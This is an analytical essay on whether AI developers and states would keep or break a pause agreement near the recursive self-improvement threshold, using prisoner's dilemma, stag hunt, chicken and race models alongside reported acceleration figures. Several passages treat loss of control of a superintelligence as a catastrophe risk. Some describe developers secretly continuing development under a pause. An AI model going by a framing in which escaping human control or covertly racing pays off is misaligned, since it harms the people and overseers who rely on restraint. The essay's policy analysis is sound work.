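# Incentives to break an AI pause agreement near the self-improvement threshold

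## The self-improvement threshold and what defection means

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which in turn helps build a still better one. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer observes that the idea remained theoretical for over half a century and that AI companies are now starting to pursue it. Also in 2026, the heads of several of those companies called for a slowdown. One way to achieve this would be a pause agreement, in which two or more developers or states commit to jointly stop or slow frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems). But each party might have the most reason to break the agreement just when self-improvement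 looks close.

The feedback loop begins when a company hands part of its coding and experiments to its current model, which makes the next model arrive sooner. The next model is better at research, so the company gives it more of the work, and the model after that arrives sooner still. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each turn of the loop also leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts work on its successor.

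The tasks AI systems still cannot do limit the speed of the self-improvement loop. If the systems did nine tenths of the research instantly, but people took as long as ever to do the last tenth, research would go only ten times as fast until the systems learned to do that last tenth too. OpenAI's staff reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of their researchers' effort, and that computing power may become a tighter limit as other limits ease.

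The self-improvement threshold is the point at which AI systems do most of the work of building better AI, so that each improvement helps produce the next.

### Why the threshold is a range

The threshold is less clear in practice than that definition suggests, because AI developers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI, in a November update also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), defines it as AI accelerating the development of future AI systems, and by that definition it is already under way. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs its own successor fully autonomously, and The Decoder reported that the company did not think anyone had built one.

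Conitzer ran into the same problem in October 2026, at a meeting where his working group had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The group soon had to ask whether it would count if people still did some of the steps but the whole process ran much faster, or if people only supplied more hardware and approved proposals they no longer understood. A large speed-up can come well before the process is fully automated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

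The available measures also differ widely. Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Over roughly the same period, the company's models improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Self-reports of productivity probably run high, but even accurate ones would not translate directly into faster progress, for the reason given above. People could therefore cite the first number to claim that the threshold had arrived, or the second to deny it.

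Benchmark scores also lag, because they measure research that has already taken place. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of Anthropic's share prospectus and found that, in an amended version dated 2 November, the company admitted it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

### How near the developers put it

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune described as a system that could set its own research questions. Without help, the intern still fails to finish most day-long tasks. By OpenAI's November figures, agents working on their own completed 46%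 of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

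Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The scale, devised by the research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4 the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July, sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, and had Claude investigate how staff did each kind of work. A separate Claude model then assigned the ratings, so Claude was grading its own contribution. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. Whether AI does most of the work at Anthropic therefore depends on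 which level one counts from.

The third measure is pace. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI helps the company make two years' progress in one. In August Anthropic reported a less than twofold acceleration, then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The finding covers well-specified tasks of the kind that benchmarks can score. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted that METR's staff disagreed about parts of it.

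Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before telling investors this, Anthropic had said in the safety documentation for its newest released model that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner says, the two statements are compatible, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is a forecast.

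Others would put the date earlier. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

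Anthropic's threshold marks the near end of the range. No company that publishes figures has reached the far end, a system that builds its successor without human involvement. OpenAI also looks further off on the pace measure. Its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024, but far from double.

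These are mostly the companies' own numbers, and both companies have been preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason for some suspicion, but METR's access makes the Anthropic estimate harder to dismiss as salesmanship. For a pause agreement, the disagreement over dates matters as much as the estimates do. A clause that said "stop before the threshold" would depend on a threshold that reviewers with inside access could not date to within several months. Conitzer suggests that the parties could make the decision clear-cut by defining a red line themselves. They would then be enforcing a substitute for the threshold, such as a cap on computing power, and would have to hope that it continued to track the threshold closely.

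### Who would pause, and what counts as defection

The players are companies and states. The companies are the handful that build frontier models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The states that matter most are the United States and China, because the leading companies operate under their laws and a state can enforce commitments that would otherwise be voluntary.

Proposals differ in what the parties would promise. A full pause would stop the training of more capable models, and perhaps also the use of AI to do AI research. A slowdown, which the companies prefer to call "pacing", would limit the rate of improvement. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, attributes the companies' preference for a slowdown to fatalism. They assume someone will build the technology eventually, so an indefinite stop is impractical, but slowing development enough might let safeguards catch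 up (Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked for less than either a pause or a slowdown. Their joint statement called for the means to slow down if necessary and noted that the tools to coordinate this do not exist yet, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

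Defection means advancing AI development while bound by a pause agreement. A party can defect openly, by announcing that it is leaving or by publicly training a forbidden model, and its rivals can then respond at once. It can also defect secretly, by appearing to comply while continuing development internally.

Secret defection would not require unusual behaviour, because companies already keep their best systems to themselves. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished three models that it had not released, and no agreement forbade that. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these internal models ruled out the claim that, apart from a single jump, the pace of progress had not changed. A rival that watched only product launches could still have made that claim, and would have missed most of the important developments.

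More disclosure is the obvious remedy, but some of the information that would reassure a rival would also help it develop AI faster. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

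Conduct can also defeat an agreement's purpose without breaking its rules. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while use for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers moving their work to models the restriction did not cover, which would not have broken the rules. An agreement that restricted particular models or kinds of training would encourage the same shift on a larger scale, and each side would have to decide whether to call it defection.

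### The payoffs

A simple two-party game can show why a party might defect. Each party either pauses or races, where racing means developing at full speed. Each of the four possible outcomes has a letter that stands for its value to the party making the choice. The last column gives the values in Conitzer's model, where racing means starting recursive self-improvement. He assigns a benefit of 1 to whoever starts and 0 to the other party. Each start also does expected damage r to both parties, and he assumes at first that the damage from two starts adds up.

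| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff | Value in Conitzer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Pause | T | 1 − r |
| Pause | Pause | R | 0 |
| Race | Race | P | 1 − 2r |
| Pause | Race | S | −r |

A dominant strategy is a choice that gives a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other party does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither party can gain by changing only its own. In Conitzer's model, racing instead of pausing changes a party's payoff by 1 − r whether the rival pauses (T minus R) or races (P minus S), so racing is dominant whenever r is below 1. But both parties do better under a joint pause than a joint race whenever r is above one half.

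The parties are tempted to cheat on a pause only when r is between one half and 1. Below that range neither wants a pause, and above it neither wants to race, even alone. At three quarters, for example, both would prefer a joint pause, worth 0 to each, to a race, but each could gain a quarter by defecting alone. The only equilibrium is for both to race, at a loss of one half each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, so a pause agreement in this range needs something beyond these payoffs to sustain it, such as inspections or penalties. The range depends on the assumption that two starts are twice as dangerous as one.

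### The claim and the counter-claim

The claim to test is that a pause is hardest to keep when the threshold looks closest, for three reasons. First, the reward for defecting would look larger, especially to anyone who believes that whoever crosses first gains a lasting advantage. Second, there would be fewer chances left to punish a cheat, so the threat of future punishment would deter less. Third, the other parties would have less time to respond. If progress has doubled in speed, a secret programme that goes unnoticed for three months gains what would once have taken six.

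The counterargument is that the danger also looks larger, which gives a party that fears the outcome for itself less reason to rush. Conitzer sets the benefit at 1, so his r is the ratio of danger to benefit. If the perceived benefit grows faster than the perceived danger, r falls and cheating becomes more attractive. Faster growth in the perceived danger can push r above 1, which removes the incentive to cheat.

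Two complications support the claim. First, if the prize and the danger both double, their ratio r stays at three quarters, but the gain from cheating doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, so a fixed penalty of 0.3 is no longer enough to deter it. Second, the parties may disagree about r. If one puts it at 1.5 and the other at 0.75, the second will race however cautious the first is, so fear can prevent defection only if everyone who could cross the threshold shares it.

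The events of autumn 2026 offer some evidence for each side. The leaders of four rival companies called for a slowdown within about a day of one another, which is hard to reconcile with a simple race to win. During those same weeks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This was not defection, because the calls for restraint were not binding. Martin's explanation is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

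No single kind of evidence can settle the matter. Formal models show exactly which assumptions make defection advantageous, but not whether those assumptions hold. Experiments and simulation games test how real people choose, though only with small sums or imaginary countries at stake. Surveys and public statements are the most direct evidence of how people weigh the potential gains against the danger, but they are also the easiest to fake because people don't have to act on what they say. Companies' actions are stronger evidence because they require a real commitment of resources, but companies have not been acting under a binding pause agreement, and much of what they do is hidden from the public. Arms control is the one field where rival states have kept and broken real agreements with their survival at stake, but there are few cases, and the weapons involved, unlike self-improving AI,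 did not help design their successors.

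## One-shot games: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

In a one-shot game, each party chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. This leaves out repetition, which can sustain cooperation that would fail in a single round, but makes it easy to examine whether a party that trusted its rival to pause would want to pause too.

Many people who write about AI assume that a pause agreement would not hold. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research institute RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and concludes that the two end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, disputes the premise, because going fast may be a bad idea even for a purely selfish party. They disagree largely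 about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with the prize, and these two estimates determine which game the parties are in.

### One model, three games

Two equally capable parties each choose whether to race or pause. Winning the race with the AI under control is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. A catastrophe, in which people lose control of the AI, is worth −9 to both. A joint pause is worth 0 to both. The chance of catastrophe is q1 if one party races and q2 if both do. A lone racer wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race and avoid a catastrophe, each has a 50% chance of winning.

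The four payoffs are then:

- T (racing while the rival pauses) = (1 − q1) × 1 + q1 × (−9) = 1 − 10q1
- R (both pausing) = 0
- P (both racing) = −9q2, because the equal chances of winning and losing cancel out
- S (pausing while the rival races) = (1 − q1) × (−1) + q1 × (−9) = −1 − 8q1

Changing only the two probabilities produces three different games.

| q1 | q2 | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
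| 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | −1.0 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 30% | 0.5 | 0 | −2.7 | −1.4 | Chicken |

When the risk is 5% throughout, a party does better by racing whether its rival pauses (0.5 instead of 0) or races (−0.45 instead of −1.4). Both therefore race and end up worse off than if both had paused.

At 20%, racing alone has an expected value of −1, so neither party wants to cheat if its rival is really pausing. But a party that expects its rival to race would rather race too, for an expected value of −1.8 instead of −2.6, because the danger exists whatever it does and racing at least gives it an even chance of winning. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one the parties reach depends on what each expects of the other.

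Chicken arises when a second racer makes things much more dangerous, for instance because each side cuts safety tests short to keep up. A lone racer still gains 0.5, but a party whose rival is already racing does better to yield (−1.4) than to race too (−2.7). A joint pause is therefore not stable. There are two stable outcomes in which the parties choose without randomizing, and in both of them one party races and the other yields. Each party then has a reason to convince the other that it can't be stopped from racing. If neither succeeds, there is a third equilibrium in which each races with a probability of about 28%, and both race about 8% of the time.

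The fourth possible game is harmony, in which pausing is best whatever the rival does. This is the case if q1 is 20% and q2 is 30%, because racing alone is then worth −1 and joining a race is slightly worse than staying out of it (−2.7 against −2.6). Parties in this game would hardly need an agreement.

### The switching point

In August 2026 a philosophy teacher who posts on the forum LessWrong as ikaxas worked out where the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt, in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The model there has a single probability of catastrophe, q, however many parties race. Let W be the value of winning and D the size of the loss from a catastrophe. A party stops being tempted to cheat once racing alone is worth no more than a joint pause:

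(1 − q)W − qD = 0, which gives q = W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good (W = 1, D = 9), the switching point is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the switching point falls to 1%. If the two are equal in size, it is 50%.

The post is a reply to people who think a pause is hopeless, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Hunter Ash, a commentator. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable around the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because the incentive to break out would be too great. Ash argued that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", since a state that paused while its rival secretly succeeded would have no way to retaliate. By the formula, a switching point above 50% means that the harm from losing control of a superintelligence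 is smaller than the benefit of winning, which is strange to believe when losing control might kill everyone.

Ash's fear of losing does not appear in the formula. According to the post, this means the fear can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the fear still affects how much trust a pause needs. In the stag hunt at a 20% risk, a party gains 1 by pausing if its rival pauses and loses 0.8 by pausing if its rival races, so it should pause only if it thinks the rival is more than 44% likely to pause. At a 15% risk it needs 63% confidence, and at exactly 10% it needs certainty. If losing the race is worth −5 instead of −1, the game at a 20% risk is still a stag hunt, but the confidence a party needs rises from 44% to 71%. If a party fears losing enough, a pause could therefore be almost as hard to reach as it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

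One reader of the post also suggested that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, because the winner could use the resources of the whole accessible universe for its own ends. The reader doubted that real leaders think this way, but added that an individual might see rapid development as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author replied that government decision-makers mostly don't take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might. If winning is worth 3 instead of 1, the switching point moves from 10% to 25%, and parties facing a 20% risk are back in a prisoner's dilemma. If the prize looks bigger as it gets closer, a pause could therefore break down even among people who take the danger seriously.

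The commenter also pointed out that a victorious rival would probably share many of the loser's values, so losing might not be so bad. This helps a pause less than one might hope. If losing lowers a party's payoff by only 0.5, both parties prefer a joint race to a joint pause when the risk is below about 2.7%, so they have no reason to agree to a pause.

The post also assumes that the first superintelligence blocks any that come later. The author accepted in the comments that dropping this assumption changes the result, because a loser's AI could then cause a catastrophe too. Suppose that in the worked model each racer's AI escapes control with the same probability q, independently of the other. The joint risk is then 2q − q². The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 10% and a stag hunt, where pausing depends on trust, only between 10% and about 11%. Above that, pausing is best whatever the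 rival does.

### Risks that add up and risks that do not

Conitzer finds the same sensitivity in a different way. When the risks from two attempts at self-improvement add up, his game is a prisoner's dilemma only if r, the expected damage from each attempt, is between one half and 1.

He then makes the opposite assumption, that either every self-improvement process would end in disaster or none would, and nobody knows which. A second attempt would therefore add no danger. With r at 1.5, the game is a stag hunt, because a party gets 0 if neither starts, −0.5 if it starts (whether or not its rival does), and −1.5 if only its rival starts. Under this assumption there is no prisoner's dilemma at any level of risk, because whenever r is below 1 both parties prefer a joint race to a joint pause.

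Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between the two. If two attempts were one and a half times as dangerous as one, his payoffs would give a prisoner's dilemma for r between two thirds and 1, and a stag hunt for r between 1 and 2. If r were above 2, neither side would want to race. The game could be chicken only if two attempts were more than twice as dangerous as one.

Conitzer's model and the worked model produce the prisoner's dilemma for different reasons. Conitzer sets the harm of a rival's success at zero, so the dilemma comes entirely from the extra danger that a second racer adds. In the worked model with a constant 5% risk, a second racer adds no danger, and the dilemma comes from rivalry, since one party's gain is the other's loss. Real developers could face both problems at once, and solving one would not solve the other.

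Conitzer illustrates how strange the racing equilibrium is with two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is as flammable as they fear, one candle is enough to burn it down. Neither would light one if living alone, but a tenant whose housemate lights candles every evening is no safer for going without. Conitzer's best explanation for this outcome is habit. The tenants used to burn tiny candles that gave off little heat, and they kept expecting each other to light candles after the shops began to sell only large ones. AI companies have pushed ahead with every earlier generation of models, so each may expect the others to push ahead with self-improvement too. If he is right, growing danger can make a joint pause the better equilibrium without making any company more likely to pause.

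### Four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer a fuller model, in which two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence. That is a reason to look closely at the assumptions, which the paper sets out in an appendix. The model has four variables:

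- The capability gap is the front-runner's lead over the laggard. At zero the two are level.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, so at the top of the scale the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, is measured against the value of a safe win and can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty determines how reliably a lead turns into victory. When it is low, even a small lead is usually enough.

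*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the paper, calls the cost of losing control a public cost. An uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its developer as much as the adversary, whereas a nuclear warhead mainly threatens the adversary.

In the model, winning by racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and winning while pausing carries no such risk. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys with different questions, whose results range from a median of about 5% for human extinction to a combined 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes.

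Depending on the four variables, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds".

| World | When it arises | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | The fear of a rival's victory outweighs the cost of lost control, most often when the states are nearly level | Both race |
| Trust | Each state would pause if the other did, but would race if the other raced | Both pause, or both race |
| Safe Harmony | Lost control would cost so much that racing is no longer worth it | Both pause |
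| Subversion | The front-runner has a comfortable lead and fears catastrophe, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races |

The formulas in the appendix give the boundaries. In a winner-take-all contest between level states, with low uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale), Preemption lasts until C reaches about 1.6, Trust runs from there to about 8.9, and Safe Harmony begins above that. If losing is set at 0 and winning at 1, the worked model's catastrophe has a C of 4 on the same scale, well inside the Trust range.

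With a gap of 0.2 between the two states, the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both were equally careful. It pauses even against a racing rival once C passes about 1.4, while the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the front-runner keeps to the pause and the laggard breaks it, even though the front-runner has more to lose from pausing.

The model makes a moratorium look more attractive than it should, because a pausing state can still win. When two states are evenly matched and uncertainty is low, a racer beats a pauser only 82% of the time, so pausing in the model resembles careful development more than a halt. A state that had really stopped would have no chance of winning, so it would need more trust in its rival before agreeing to stop.

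The treatment of uncertainty matters most for a pause near the self-improvement threshold. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, a racer's chance of beating an equally advanced rival that pauses drops to 68%, and the boundaries of the Trust range fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A less severe catastrophe is then enough to make pausing rational. As the threshold approaches, the parties should become surer that it can be crossed and that a sprint would win, which pushes the boundaries back up. The model thus supports the claim that restraint gets harder near the threshold, unless the perceived harm from losing control rises enough to offset this.

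Roussel and colleagues believe that this cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes since 2023. These show more concern, but none measures C, which depends on how leaders weigh a catastrophe against victory. The KU Leuven essay concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the cost. The model also gives both states the same C, so it leaves out the case where one is frightened and the other isn't.

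*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same pattern in a model where two firms keep adjusting their speed instead of choosing once. Racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium when risk is intermediate, and racing is not an equilibrium when risk is high.

### The trust dilemma and its racing equilibrium

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-known argument that states are already in a stag hunt. It grants the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed, rational and chiefly concerned with survival. It then argues that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy would have reason to attack the project before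 it was finished. If a state lost control of a system able to defeat any army, the system would threaten that state too. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the means to take over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would prefer joint restraint to winning such a race, and would race only if it expected its rival to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. According to Roussel and colleagues, Robin Young argued for the same view in a 2025 paper.

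The argument requires T to be lower than R, so that a state sure of its rival's restraint would still choose not to race. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and say that a "non-negligible" probability of one of the dangers is enough. Yet 5% is hardly negligible, and it gives a prisoner's dilemma in the worked model. If war and political takeover are about as bad as losing control of the AI, the three risks together would have to reach 10% to remove the temptation to race. They may well be that high, but this is an empirical claim that the racing camp's assumptions don't establish.

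Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, then argue that it overestimates the gains from racing and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If starting a project reliably leads a rival to start one too, the side that starts first never gets the temptation payoff T. It can choose only between a joint pause and a joint race, and in the worked model at 5% the pause is better (0 against −0.45). This reasoning holds only if the rival notices the project in time to respond, so it doesn't apply to secret projects.

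In a stag hunt, a party that is certain its rival will comply with a pause agreement will comply too, but in a prisoner's dilemma it will still cheat unless something makes cheating worse for it than complying. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation between AI agents, attributes defection to fear in a stag hunt and to both fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) add in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt.

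Katzke and Futerman therefore expect imperfect inspections to be sufficient. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, cheating on a pausing rival is worth 2, a joint race 1, and pausing alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is more than one-ninth. The threshold in the worked model is much higher, at 44% for a 20% risk, so how reliable inspections need to be depends heavily on the payoffs one assumes.

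A stag hunt still has a racing equilibrium, and *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how states could end up in it. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers any Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. A government concerned only with survival will then build, because 10% is less than 20%, even though it would be happy for nobody to build one. Inspections that lowered its estimate of the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision.

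One party's optimism about the risk can also lead a more pessimistic rival to race out of fear. Suppose one party puts the risk at 5% and its rival puts it at 20%. The optimist races whatever its rival does. The pessimist would have kept to a joint pause, but it races too because it estimates its payoff at −1.8 if it races and −2.6 if it pauses alone. In Conitzer's game with risks that add up, a party frightened enough to prefer not to race alone would also stay out when its rival raced, whereas in a stag hunt it joins the race even though it believes the race is a terrible idea.

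A pause is harder to sustain with more parties. Suppose a company faces the payoffs of the stag hunt at 20% and has four rivals, any one of which could spoil the pause by racing. For pausing to be worthwhile, the company needs to be at least 44% sure that all four will pause. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to pause, each must be about 82% likely to do so. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, finds a similar effect in a model of firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms in the model, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

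## Race models: winner-take-all beliefs and uncertainty about rivals

Besides choosing whether to race or pause, a developer in a real race decides how much safety work to skip, usually without knowing how far along its rivals are. Race models describe that decision and what a party would face if a pause agreement failed, which affects how tempted it is to break the agreement first.

### How much safety a team gives up

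*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team randomly receives a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

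A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so a winner-take-all belief means a high e. The parameter μ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is small, almost any team can win by skipping precautions.

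The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

**No team knows any capability, even its own.** All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain per unit of safety cut, se/μ, equal to the loss, 1/n, gives s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. An extra rival doesn't change the gain from cutting safety, but it makes each team less likely to win, so a team's own precautions matter less to it.

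When each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams cut safety the most because they have little chance of winning otherwise. Even the strongest possible team is no more careful than a team with no information about capabilities.

**When every team knows every team's capability**, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake the leader, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader sets s = Δ/e, which makes these equal, because the second team would overtake it at any higher s. With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer together, which lowers s.

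With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Adding teams or making capabilities public can sometimes lower the risk. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because the winner is then more likely to be a team strong enough to take precautions and stay ahead. With two teams, μ at 1.5 and enmity at 0.5, making all capabilities public lowers the risk from 33% to 30%.

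Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case, the safest in their race model, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. AI companies are no longer in that case, since they now measure how much their own models speed up research. Teams in the race model cannot stop, and even one that chooses complete safety is still competing. The race model therefore fits a slowdown, where development continues under restraint, better than a full pause.

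### When knowing more helps

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. A variable called decisiveness, m, determines how reliably a lead in performance (capability minus safety) turns into victory. A lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time if m is 6 and 88% of the time if m is 20. In the limit as m grows, the best performer always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

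Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners then gives a larger advantage. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

The disagreement comes from how two rivals behave when they find out that they are level. If the smallest lead decides the race, both cut safety drastically. Once luck plays a bigger part, cutting safety gains them little, so they quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak teams that gamble because they don't know how far behind they are. These teams change their behaviour more slowly than level rivals do as luck becomes more important, but they might give up if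 they could see the leader's position.

The missile race of the 1950s is an example of dangerous ignorance about a rival. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40.

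The atomic bomb has been used as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing key results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb could be built soon. Spending rose sharply, and the United States went on to test the bomb although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable. This fits the claim that restraint gets harder as the prize gets closer. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have sped up the project anyway.

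A similar change could happen near the self-improvement threshold. As developers grow surer that they can cross it, decisiveness rises, and learning that a rival is equally advanced does more harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour openness early in a race and secrecy in its final stages, but a pause agreement needs inspections most in those final stages. Inspectors could resolve this conflict by confirming that a rival had stopped training without revealing how good its models were. However, neither model includes an agreement, so neither accounts for the trust that openness could build.

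### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

In a contest of this kind, a small improvement in performance changes the chance of winning most when the odds are even. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the same improvement changes that chance about a third as much.

Economists found a similar pattern in the 1980s in models of patent races, where firms spend money on research and the first to finish gets the patent. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed in 1983 that even a small lead can end such a race. If the follower can see that it is behind and has no way to leap ahead, the leader can match any increase in its effort and still finish first, so the follower drops out and the leader can slow down. Harris and Vickers reached a similar result in 1985. In a later model that included luck, they found that both firms try harder as the gap between them closes, and that the leader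 tries harder than the follower.

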